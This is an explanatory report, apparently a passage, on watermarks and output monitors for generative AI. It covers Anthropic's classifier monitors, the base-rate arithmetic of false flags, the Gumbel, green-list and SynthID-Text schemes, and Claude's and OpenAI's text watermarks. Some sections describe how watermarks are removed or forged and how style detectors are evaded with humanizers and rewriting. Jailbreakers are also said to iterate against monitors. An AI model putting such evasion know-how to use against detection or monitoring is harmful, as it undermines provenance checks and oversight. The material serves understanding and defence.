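# Watermarking and output monitoring as safeguards for deployed generative AI

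## What watermarks and output monitors do, and how their errors are measured

Watermarking and output monitoring are two safeguards that companies apply to the text, images and other output of their generative AI models. A watermark is a signal that the company places in the content itself, during generation or just after it, and that a matching detector can find later. An output monitor is an automated system that inspects what a deployed model produces and blocks it or flags it for review. Many companies also attach signed metadata, a cryptographically signed record of how a file was made and who edited it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, use all three, partly because the European Union has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2, 2026.

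### From the model to the public

When someone asks Claude for a page about November weather, a classifier, a model that sorts inputs or outputs into categories such as allowed and harmful, scores the request before the answer is written. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its classifier also scores the answer as the model writes it, in batches of tokens (units of text, each roughly three quarters of an English word), so it can stop an answer partway through. To save money, the system checks every exchange with a cheap classifier and passes only suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic in one version, to a more accurate and more expensive classifier. The cheap classifier can wrongly flag many exchanges because a flag leads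 to a second check rather than a refusal.

A text watermark is added as the model picks each token. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…", where either "overcast" or "grey" would fit. Normally a random number decides between them. With watermarking, the randomness comes from a secret key combined with the few preceding words, and anyone who has the key can later check whether a long run of choices fits it. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice nothing, but an observer who knows pi could work out the pattern from their moves. The method needs more than one suitable token to choose from. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the watermark can't influence the choice. The openness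 of these choices is called entropy, and stories have more of it than code and factual passages.

Once the answer reaches the user, the watermark survives copying and pasting because it consists of the words themselves. The monitor can no longer affect that answer, but the company can still act on the account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes staff who investigate patterns of violations and then warn users or close accounts. It also describes software that summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together, since an automated influence operation may look harmless one message at a time. That kind of review requires stored data. Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with its Fable 5 model because, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and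 accounts, and will be missed if each exchange is checked and immediately discarded.

OpenAI checks image requests at several stages, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. A language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policies and can refuse it. A second model then checks the prompt together with any pictures the user has uploaded, and later checks the finished image before the user sees it. The image file carries both signed metadata in an industry format called C2PA and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind that sits in the pixels. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that metadata can hold more information, but a screenshot, a resize or an upload can destroy it, and the watermark is more likely to survive. Later, automated systems and human reviewers look for continuing misuse related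 to biological weapons and suspend some accounts.

OpenAI tested the whole chain with prompts that it wrote to provoke forbidden images. For the main model, 77.0% of them ended in a safe image, the system blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced an unsafe image that a user would have seen. (These were hostile prompts, so the figure is no guide to how often ordinary users meet such images.)

### Attribution and prevention

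The unsafe images that got through would have carried the same metadata and watermark as harmless images, because these marks are for attribution. They help establish whether a model was involved in making something. The monitor handles prevention, which means determining whether an output should reach anyone.

A watermark records where content came from, not whether it is harmful, so it prevents nothing by itself. A fake photograph of a politician deceives viewers just as well with an invisible watermark in it. The watermark helps only when someone runs the detector and acts on the result, for instance when a platform labels the picture or takes it down. According to Anthropic, Claude's text watermark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation, so it does not identify who generated the text.

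A monitor does not help someone examining a file found online, because its verdict stays in the company's records and nothing in the file shows that a check took place. The file may also have come from a source the monitor never covered, such as another company's service or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A company could in principle compare a suspicious text with its stored outputs. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, calls this retrieval-based detection and points out that it requires the developer to indefinitely store everything its users generate. Open-weight models are a problem for watermarks too, because disabling the watermark can be as simple as deleting a few lines of code (Srinivasan, 2024).

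A match with Anthropic's watermark key means that Claude probably had a part in the text, but the absence of a match means very little, since the text might be short or heavily edited, or might come from another company's model with a different key. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* calls even a positive result "not fully conclusive", and OpenAI's public checking tool gives no conclusion when it finds no signal. Anyone can use the tool on Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* to look for Claude's metadata in a file, but that tool does not check text. Anthropic has opened its text detector only to approved organisations, including regulators, news media, researchers and educational institutions.

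### Watermark detectors and style detectors

Most people who have had a text "checked for AI" have encountered tools such as Pangram and GPTZero, which don't have any company's watermark key. These tools instead estimate from the writing itself whether a model produced it. Anthropic mentions the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and unusually frequent use of the word "quietly" as two of the signs of model-written text.

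A style detector can cover any model, including those whose developers don't watermark their output, but nobody can calculate its error rate in advance. With a watermark, the operator can compute the probability that unmarked text would match the key by chance and set the threshold for flagging text accordingly. To measure a style detector's error rate, someone has to run it on human writing and count how often it wrongly flags the text, and the result applies only to similar writing.

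The best style detectors now rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 human passages from before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. A detector with a true error rate of around 0.6% could still flag none of 495 passages, so a larger test is useful. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran Pangram on 5,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018, and it wrongly flagged one. Srinivasan's 2024 judgement that style detectors produce too many false accusations is out of date for tools of this quality.

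His other worry, that AI text would get better at passing as human, has proved more accurate. In Epoch AI's test, all three tools caught nearly everything that models wrote from a plain prompt. When the model was first shown five passages by a particular author and imitated them, the tools missed between 10% and 18% of the text overall, and about a quarter or more of the scientific writing. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite the same abstracts. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. They also trained their own detectors. Those trained only on Meta's earlier models had caught over 99% of rewrites, but they caught only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Detection collapsed where a new model's vocabulary differed most from its predecessors'. A style detector's detection rate therefore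 means little without the names of the models whose text it was tested on. Watermarks avoid this problem because a company can put its mark in each new model, however that model writes.

### Careless users, ordinary editors and evaders

How well these methods work depends heavily on what users do with the output. Some paste a model's answer unchanged into an essay or a website. Others have a model polish their own draft, or rework a draft the model wrote, without trying to hide anything. A few try to defeat detection.

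Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested AI-text detectors on 642 published abstracts and AI versions of them. When a model wrote a new abstract from the article, Pangram missed fewer than 3%. When the model only refined an existing abstract, Pangram flagged 64% of the results for abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% for those from 2023–2025. After the texts were run through a "humanizer", a commercial tool that rewrites text to evade detectors, more than 96% of the AI versions went undetected by both Pangram and GPTZero. A scholar who openly uses AI to polish a paragraph is therefore far more likely to be flagged than one who generates the whole text and disguises it. This result is slightly weakened because the "refine" instruction asked for a real rewrite, not just corrected grammar, and the test covered only one humanizer. Still, the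 numbers seem to support the paper's conclusion that a score should never stand alone as evidence of misconduct.

The strength of a watermark in edited text depends on how many of the words the model chose. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, there may be too few changes to detect. If Claude translates an essay, it chooses every word, so the whole text carries the watermark even though the argument is entirely the author's. Anda Bologa, in a 2026 article for the policy institute CEPA, describes an analyst who spends a week on research and then asks a model to make the English sound natural. An employer who finds the watermark could conclude that the analyst did not write the report. Anthropic acknowledges that someone trying to evade detection can remove its watermark by rewriting the text completely, though light editing probably won't remove it. Metadata is easier to lose,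 and a user can remove it unknowingly by taking a screenshot.

Monitors deal with a similar range of users. Careless users ask openly for something forbidden. Ordinary users ask legitimate questions that happen to resemble forbidden ones, as a nurse might about lethal doses. Evaders write jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent, and keep changing them until one works. A detection rate from a fixed set of test prompts is a poor guide to how well a monitor catches evaders, because they will look for prompts the test didn't cover.

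### How often a flag is right

Three quantities describe a detector's errors. The detection rate is the share of marked or harmful items that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked or harmless items that it flags. The base rate is the share of all checked items that are marked or harmful, which depends on the material rather than the detector.

Someone who has to act on a flag needs a fourth number, the share of flags that are correct. With detection rate *d*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, it is

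*d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

The numerator counts the true flags, and the denominator counts all flags. When *b* is very small, harmless items are so numerous that even a tiny *f* can produce far more false flags than true ones. Two hypothetical cases illustrate this.

| Case | Items checked | Marked or harmful | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
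| Essays, many marked | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| Essays, few marked | 1,000 | 10 | 8 | about 10 | 45% |
| Exchanges with a model | 10,000,000 | 100 | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |

In the first two rows, a school checks 1,000 essays for a watermark, with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. If 100 essays carry the mark, about nine in ten flags are correct. A flag is then a good reason to talk to a student and ask for drafts, but not to punish them without a hearing, because nine of the 89 flagged students are innocent. If only 10 essays carry the mark, most flags are wrong, because the same detector catches eight marked essays and still wrongly flags about ten students. Correct and false flags are equal in number at about 12 marked essays in 1,000, and a school usually doesn't know whether it has more or fewer than that. Srinivasan thought a 1% false positive rate unlikely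 to be good enough for education, and these figures support that view. Even a correct flag shows only that a model was used on the text.

With a stricter detector that had the false positive rate Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram, one in 5,000, the school should expect about 0.2 false flags in the whole pile, so almost any flag would be correct. But the detector would also miss about eight of the ten AI essays if the students had used a model like Muse-Glimmer. Running many detectors on the same text raises the false positive rate. Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 detectors, each set to a 1% false positive rate, and together they flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. False positives can accumulate in the same way when someone checks a text against several AI companies' watermarks.

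The third row is a monitor on a chat service. Ten million exchanges contain 100 harmful ones, and the monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. The 95% and the count of 100 are invented for the example, but the false positive rate is realistic. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic, and since nearly all traffic is harmless, nearly all of those flags must be false. In the example, the monitor raises about 5,100 flags, of which 95 are true, or roughly one in 54. The previous version of Cunningham and colleagues' system had a rate of 0.38%, which would give about 38,000 false flags here.

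Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the system only blocks the answer, it stops 95 of the 100 dangerous answers, but about one harmless exchange in 2,000 also fails, and the user rephrases or gives up. Many companies would accept that for weapons questions. If the system closed accounts at the first flag, it would ban more than fifty innocent customers for each guilty one. A person could review every flag, but this would be expensive, since 5,100 flags at five minutes each would take about 425 hours.

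Security engineers faced this problem earlier, in detecting break-ins to computer networks. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in the performance of detection software, because break-ins are so rare among the events it monitors. Past a certain point, reducing false alarms helps more than catching a few more break-ins.

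One way to reduce false flags is to look at accounts instead of single exchanges, but counting flags is not enough because false flags are not random. If they were, a harmless user with 100 exchanges a month would have about a 5% chance of getting one and only about a 1 in 800 chance of getting two or more, so a second flag would be much stronger evidence than the first. In practice, a toxicologist will set off the same classifier week after week for the same innocent reason, and the number of flags will not distinguish that account from a poisoner's. Someone has to read the conversations, and even as automated review improves, Anthropic still sees value in having a person confirm real misuse and clear false positives.

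## How Google watermarks Gemini text

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since May 2024. The method, SynthID-Text, shares a brand with Google's invisible watermark for images, but it marks text through the choice of words. In the Google DeepMind paper *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) explain how it works and describe Gemini as, to their knowledge, the first large-scale deployment of such a watermark. SynthID-Text builds on two simpler schemes, one that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed at OpenAI in 2022 and one that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023.

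### How a model picks the next token

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which had about 100,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT models in 2022. Software on the company's server then draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the server always takes the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it draws less likely tokens more often.

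All three schemes leave the model unchanged and alter only the random draw of each token. As in Claude's watermark, the secret key and the last few tokens together produce a seed, a number that fixes the result of a random-looking calculation. The detector later recomputes the seeds from the text and scores how well the tokens fit them.

The detector doesn't need the user's prompt or the model's probabilities, because each seed depends only on the key and the few preceding tokens. If someone copies three paragraphs from the middle of an answer, the detector can still score all but the first few tokens, because the tokens before them are missing.

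### Aaronson's keyed randomness

In Aaronson's scheme, the seed determines a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. When several tokens are equally likely, the server picks the one with the highest *r*. Aaronson explained in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022) that this choice looks uniformly random to anyone without the key, but someone with the key can add up the chosen tokens' numbers and see that the total is far too high to be chance.

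When the probabilities differ, taking the highest *r* would let unlikely words win too often. The general rule, which Aaronson discussed in an interview with Filan (2023), takes the token with the highest value of *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the token's probability. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 75% and "grey" 25%, and their numbers are 0.6 and 0.9. Then "overcast" gets 0.6^(4/3), or 0.51, and "grey" gets 0.9^4, or 0.66, so "grey" wins. Had its number been 0.8, "grey" would have got only 0.41 and lost. Averaged over all possible seeds, each token wins exactly as often as its probability says it should. (The quantity −ln(*r*)/*p* behaves like a random waiting time with rate *p*, and the shortest of several such waits belongs to each token with a probability proportional to its rate.)

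*MirrorMark* (2026), a paper on a later watermark, explains that the detector finds values of *r* spread evenly between 0 and 1 in unmarked text and skewed towards 1 in marked text. The usual score is the sum of −ln(1 − *r*) over the text. Each term averages 1 in unmarked text, but in marked text the average depends on the probability the model gave the token. It is 2.08 at 25%, 1.5 at 50% and exactly 1 at 100%. Tokens with a probability of 100% therefore add noise to the score but no signal.

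Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype, and Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal. Inserting or deleting a few words left most of the signal in place, but Aaronson conceded that paraphrasing the text with another AI would defeat the watermark. OpenAI chose not to deploy the scheme at the time. Aaronson later called it the "Gumbel Softmax Scheme" in *Theory and AI Alignment*, and most researchers now call it Gumbel sampling.

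### Green lists, text length and entropy

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposed a blunter method. At each position, the seed randomly splits the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the server raises the probability of every green token before the draw. The split changes with the preceding words, so no word is always green. Marked text contains more green tokens than the roughly 50% that occur by chance in unmarked text.

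How much more often green tokens appear depends on how strongly the model already prefers one token. Suppose the server multiplies the odds of green tokens by four. If a green token and a red token are equally likely, the green one's probability rises from 50% to 80%. If the model gives the red token a 99% probability and the green one 1%, the green one's rises only to about 4%, so the red token is still nearly always chosen.

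The detector counts the green tokens. Goldwasser, in *Watermarking Notes*, gives the test in a general form for lists of any size. With half the vocabulary green, it becomes

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4),

where *T* is the number of tokens and *G* the number of green ones. The numerator is the excess of green tokens over the expected half. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of the excess or shortfall that chance alone would produce.

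If 60% of a text's tokens are green, then at 200 tokens, or about 150 words, *G* is 120 and *z* is 20/√50, or 2.83. At 400 tokens, *G* is 240 and *z* is 40/10, or 4.0. *z* rises because doubling the length doubles the excess of green tokens but multiplies the standard deviation by only √2. By the normal approximation, about 1 in 430 unmarked texts would reach a *z* of 2.83, and about 1 in 32,000 would reach 4.0. A university that checked 10,000 unmarked essays would expect about 23 false flags with a threshold of 2.83 and probably none with a threshold of 4.0.

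Low entropy reduces the green share. Suppose names, dates and quotations force half of the tokens in a text. The forced tokens are green about half the time by chance. If 60% of the free tokens are green, the whole text is 55% green. If only a quarter of the tokens are free, the overall share is 52.5%.

| Tokens | *z* if all tokens are free (60% green) | *z* if half are free (55% green) | *z* if a quarter are free (52.5% green) |
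|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,600 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 6,400 | 16.00 | 8.00 | 4.00 |

If the share of free tokens halves, the detector needs four times as much text for the same confidence. A 300-word story can therefore give a clearer result than a 1,000-word factual summary, because more of its tokens are free. Human edits dilute the watermark in the same way. The formula also counts every token as independent evidence, which is wrong when a text repeats a phrase, because the repeated tokens get the same colours each time.

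### The tournament in SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text keeps the keyed seed but chooses each token through a knockout tournament. The server hashes the key together with the last four tokens, turning them into a random-looking number that serves as the seed. It uses the seed to give each token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round, which Dathathri and colleagues call a *g*-value. It then draws candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token can enter several times. In each round, the server pairs the candidates at random and keeps the one in each pair with the higher *g*-value for that round, breaking ties at random. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

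A tournament with two rounds, which the paper calls layers, needs four candidates. Suppose the model is continuing "The weather today was cold and", and three next words are possible.

| Word | Model's probability | *g*-value, layer 1 | *g*-value, layer 2 | Probability of winning with this seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 50% | 0 | 1 | 32.5% |
| grey | 30% | 1 | 1 | 58.5% |
| windy | 20% | 1 | 0 | 9% |

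The server draws "overcast", "grey", "overcast" and "windy". In the first layer, "grey" and "windy" each have a *g*-value of 1 and each beat an "overcast", which has a 0. In the second layer, "grey" has a 1 and "windy" a 0, so the model writes "grey". When "grey" later appears after the same four tokens in a text being checked, the detector recomputes its two *g*-values and gets two ones. One such result can't show that the text is watermarked, because a quarter of words would match by chance. Over a few hundred tokens, the average *g*-value stays near 0.5 in unmarked text and rises above that in watermarked text.

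The last column of the table comes from a shortcut. Each layer multiplies a word's probability by 1 + *g* − *S*, where *S* is the combined probability of all the words with a *g*-value of 1. In the first layer, *S* is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so "overcast" falls to 25%, "grey" rises to 45% and "windy" rises to 30%. The second layer repeats the calculation with these new probabilities. The shortcut matters in practice because Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 layers, and a literal 30-layer tournament would need more than a billion candidates for every token. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) uses the same kind of formula for a related watermark.

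The shortcut also makes it easy to calculate how entropy affects the watermark. In the first layer, the average *g*-value of the winner is 0.5 + (1 − *c*)/4, where *c* is the probability that two independent draws from the model give the same token. With two equally likely words, *c* is 0.5 and the average is 0.625. If one word has a probability of 99%, the average is 0.505, almost the same as for unmarked text. Extra layers provide more evidence per token, but each one uses up some of the available randomness, so later layers contribute less.

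Low entropy could become a bigger problem as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of their next token and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further.

### Distortionary and non-distortionary settings

In the example, the seed nearly doubled the chance of "grey". Some other seeds would lower it, and with two candidates in each match the increases and decreases cancel exactly. Averaged over all seeds, *g* and *S* are both 0.5, so the multiplier 1 + *g* − *S* averages 1 and every word keeps its original probability. Dathathri and colleagues call this property non-distortionary.

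With three or more candidates in each match, the watermark becomes stronger but the cancellation fails. If a word has a probability of 90% and its only rival has 10%, two-candidate matches choose the first word 90% of the time on average, and three-candidate matches choose it 88.2% of the time. (The green-list method with odds multiplied by four gives 86.6%.) These small differences apply at every position and always favour less probable words. Google chose the non-distortionary setting, with two candidates per match, for Gemini.

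Even with that setting, the text can fall into repetitive loops, because the same four tokens produce the same seed and so the same preferences each time they recur in an answer. SynthID-Text therefore skips the watermark whenever it has already used that four-token context in the same response. A company can extend this check to earlier responses, which protects quality more strictly but makes the watermark harder to detect and takes more computation. Dathathri and colleagues mostly limited the check to one response, accepting that different answers to the same prompt would become somewhat less varied.

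Outsiders may still be able to notice a "non-distortionary" watermark. It preserves the model's word probabilities on average over all keys, but a company uses a particular key, and with that key a given context always favours the same words. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, exploited this on a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B. He varied a run of digits at the end of a sentence, and had the model repeat the sentence and then choose one of four words. With SynthID-Text switched on, the choices shifted consistently as the digits changed, which did not happen with the unmarked model, and he could measure this without using the key. Christ, Gunn and Zamir designed a watermark that is cryptographically indistinguishable from ordinary output, which Aaronson, in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, describes as a substantial improvement on his own scheme.

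### The detector's three answers

The simplest SynthID-Text detector averages the *g*-values over all tokens and layers. A better version gives more weight to the early layers, which carry more signal. Dathathri and colleagues got their best results from a Bayesian detector, which is trained on examples of watermarked and unwatermarked text and estimates the probability that a new text is watermarked.

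Google's *SynthID*, a guide for developers who want to watermark their own models, describes three possible detection results: watermarked, not watermarked and uncertain. The operator sets two thresholds. A text that scores above the upper one counts as watermarked, a text below the lower one counts as not watermarked, and anything in between is uncertain. Moving the thresholds apart reduces both false positives and false negatives but leaves more texts uncertain. A teacher checking one-page essays could well get many uncertain results, and a low error rate among the rest would then be of limited help.

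The choice of detector for accusations is disputed. With the simple averages, the operator can calculate the false positive rate in advance, whereas the Bayesian detector's thresholds depend on its training examples. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a competing watermark, rejects the Bayesian detector for this reason and evaluates SynthID-Text with a calculated *z*-score instead, arguing that a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation. I think that is the right choice for a disciplinary hearing, even if it misses more watermarked texts. A platform that only wants to estimate how much of its content comes from Gemini could reasonably prefer the more sensitive Bayesian detector.

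### The 2024 evidence on quality and detection

Before the rollout, Google sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Dathathri and colleagues compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

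This is good evidence that ordinary users did not notice the watermark. It is weaker evidence about specialised work, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are crude and cover only the responses that users chose to rate. A smaller study partly addresses this limitation. Raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions that called for an explanation of several sentences, all written by Gemma 7B-IT, a small open-weight model from Google. They showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Automated benchmarks showed no significant loss either. The watermark slowed Gemma by 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds per token.

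Dathathri and colleagues tested detection on marked text from two Gemma models and Mistral 7B-IT, which they compared with unmarked human answers to the same kind of question. They measured how the detection rate changed with text length at a false positive rate of 1%. SynthID-Text detected more marked text than Gumbel sampling did at the same length, and its advantage was larger at low temperatures, where there is less entropy. In 200-token texts, SynthID-Text in its distortionary setting also had a higher detection rate than green lists for the same loss of quality.

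These results support Google's choice of method, but they are weak evidence of the detection rate for Gemini today. The test models were small, and a current Gemini model may well assign higher probabilities to its top word choices. A false positive rate of 1% is also too high for many uses, as the essay example in the previous section showed, and a stricter threshold would detect less of the watermarked text.

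The comparison with Gumbel sampling may not be final either, since it depends on how each scheme's detector scores the text. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposed a new detector for Aaronson's scheme. Lattimore proved that it is close to the best any watermark can do without knowledge of the model, under the simplifying assumption that the probabilities at each position are independent draws from one source.

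### Which Gemini products mark their text

Google has watermarked text in the Gemini app and website since May 14, 2024, when Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced the feature. Google has given contradictory public answers about whether it also watermarks text from the API, which other companies use to build Gemini into their own products. An older thread on its developer forum, *SynthID- only in web/app or also Ai Studio/API*, includes a reply that SynthID applied only to images and not to anything from the API.

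In 2026 the developer of a small European game asked again, in a thread titled *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, because EU law now required a machine-readable mark on the game's AI-written scenes. The first person to reply said that API text had no watermark and that Google had no plans to add one. On August 19, after checking with the team, the same person corrected this and said that text from the API does carry the watermark, as does text from AI Studio and Antigravity, two of Google's developer tools.

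That correction is the best available answer, and it fits Aaronson's August 2026 statement that Google uses SynthID in all its Gemini text models. A developer asked whether the same holds for Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, but got no explicit confirmation. A later reply on Google's behalf said that the company does not publish activation dates for individual models, so nobody outside Google can tell from the thread whether API text from early 2025, for example, should carry the watermark.

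Outsiders can't check the text either. Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on October 7, 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*), but Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists only images, video and audio as files it can check. The open-source text detector works only for people who run their own model with their own keys. Google is developing text support for a detection service on its cloud platform but has given no release date. Aaronson complains that these restrictions have made the watermark of limited use to his academic colleagues, who keep asking him how to tell whether students are cheating and whom he mostly sends to Pangram for now.

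### Limits on removal and forgery

Google acknowledges in its developer guide that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. A better design might survive more of this, but *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang et al., 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can survive every rewrite that preserves the text's quality. The result holds even if the key and the detector are secret and the rewriter doesn't know which scheme the company uses.

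The proof makes two main assumptions. The first is that the person can judge whether a changed text still answers the original request well. The second is that they can make changes that often preserve quality, and that a series of these changes can lead to practically any other good answer in a reasonable time. A detector that rarely flags unmarked text must treat nearly all possible good answers as unmarked, so someone who keeps making such changes will probably reach an answer without the mark.

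Both assumptions are plausible for a school essay or a product review, where thousands of versions would do equally well. They are less plausible for a long technical report, where a small change can introduce an error that the rewriter cannot spot. But such texts often have low entropy, so their watermark may have been weak already. The theorem does not show that removal takes little effort or that most people will attempt it. Aaronson expects watermarks in a text's meaning, rather than its exact tokens, to be much harder to remove, but they come with no guarantee, and the theorem applies to them too.

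The opposite problem is forgery, in which someone produces text that the detector wrongly attributes to Gemini. Dathathri and colleagues list this among the known weaknesses of watermarks like theirs, along with "stealing", in which an outsider learns enough about the pattern to imitate or remove it. Google's guide warns developers to keep their watermark settings private because anyone who had them could easily copy the mark. A leaked key would cast doubt on every positive result, including those for texts written before the leak if nobody can prove their dates.

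The false positive rate doesn't protect against forgery, because it measures how often text matches the key by accident, and a forger produces the match deliberately. Robustness to editing makes the problem somewhat worse, since a watermark that survives small edits also survives one that reverses the meaning of a sentence. A positive result can therefore support the claim that Gemini produced much of a text, but it can't establish that Gemini produced a particular sentence. If the dispute is about one defamatory line, an investigator would need other evidence, such as the account's stored conversations.

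## Text watermarks in Claude, ChatGPT and Mistral's models

OpenAI had a prototype text watermark in 2022, more than a year before Google switched one on in Gemini, but kept the watermark out of ChatGPT until October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the company had spent about two years debating whether to release it. In one survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if its text carried a watermark and a rival's did not. In another, people around the world favoured a detection tool by about four to one. BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* describes two further concerns, that people could easily get around the watermark and that it might harm non-native English speakers. These writers often use a model to polish their sentences, so a detector could bring them under suspicion for a harmless use.

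The commercial worry depended on rivals leaving their text unmarked, and EU law has largely removed it by requiring all providers to mark theirs. The other two worries remain and help explain why OpenAI's 2026 release is so cautious.

### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026. Claude models launched since August 2 have had it from launch, and Anthropic has been adding it to older models. Anthropic now lists 19 models with the watermark, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. The watermark may be unreliable for six of the older models when a developer changes the temperature or the two settings that limit sampling to the most likely tokens. It also covers Claude text accessed through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

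Anthropic's watermark applies in every country because the company doesn't yet have "a durable way to scope it by region", though it says it will keep looking at other approaches. Users can't turn the watermark off. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that Anthropic first disclosed the change in a help-centre update instead of a product announcement, and takes this as a sign that the company sees it as compliance work.

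Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, the tournament scheme that Gemini uses. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic doesn't explain how its version differs from Google's. Outsiders don't know how many tournament layers it has or how many preceding tokens are used to compute the seed. Both numbers affect how much text a detector needs and how well the watermark survives editing. Google's 2024 detection results came from small models and can't be assumed to hold for Claude.

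Anthropic gives more detail about which kinds of text carry the mark. Translations carry it in full, while proofread essays carry very little of it because Claude copies nearly every word when it writes the essay out again. Code falls in between, because much of a program is fixed but its comments are ordinary prose and can carry the mark. Anyone checking whether Claude wrote a program will therefore often have to rely mostly on the comments.

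Anthropic has given no detection rate or false positive rate for any of these uses. Without them, an organisation with access to the detector can't work out how often a flag would be right, even if it carefully estimates what share of its texts are marked. Anthropic promises more detailed technical guidance. It also reports that internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but it gives no figures for those tests either.

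The detector is in private preview. Besides the groups already mentioned, law enforcement, fact-checkers and EU civil society groups can apply, and so can some companies that are legally required to check the marks on their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

### How textGrain works

OpenAI announced its watermark, textGrain, on October 5, 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" and describes a phased release. Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) reports that the company promised to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU within weeks. API customers anywhere can turn on the watermark, which is off by default, for selected models. OpenAI did not name those models or explain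 what makes ChatGPT text eligible.

textGrain is designed to address a side effect of Aaronson's scheme, in which the key and the preceding words fully determine the next token, so a user who repeats a question can get the same answer. In textGrain, the key changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens, but the choice among them stays partly random. Li Xiang, the technical report's first author, gave a simplified example in an interview with Fan Xiaoli (樊晓丽, 2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose the model is completing "The weather today is very" and gives "warm" and "cold" a probability of 50% each. Half of all possible keys raise "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over the keys, the two words are still equally likely, but under any one key one of them is more likely, and the detector can use the key to determine which.

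The technical report measures how much entropy, or randomness, this tilt removes. A 50–50 choice contains 1 bit of entropy and a 70–30 choice contains 0.88 bits, so the key has used 12% of the available entropy. In Aaronson's scheme, the key would use all of it. OpenAI limits the share of the entropy that the key may use at each token.

*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) sets out the full procedure. The software uses the key to sort the vocabulary into blocks and give each block a random score. It then moves probability towards the high-scoring blocks as far as the budget allows, draws a block, and picks a token inside it in proportion to the model's own probabilities. The detector recomputes the score of each token's block and adds up the scores much as in Aaronson's scheme.

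### What textGrain detects, before and after editing

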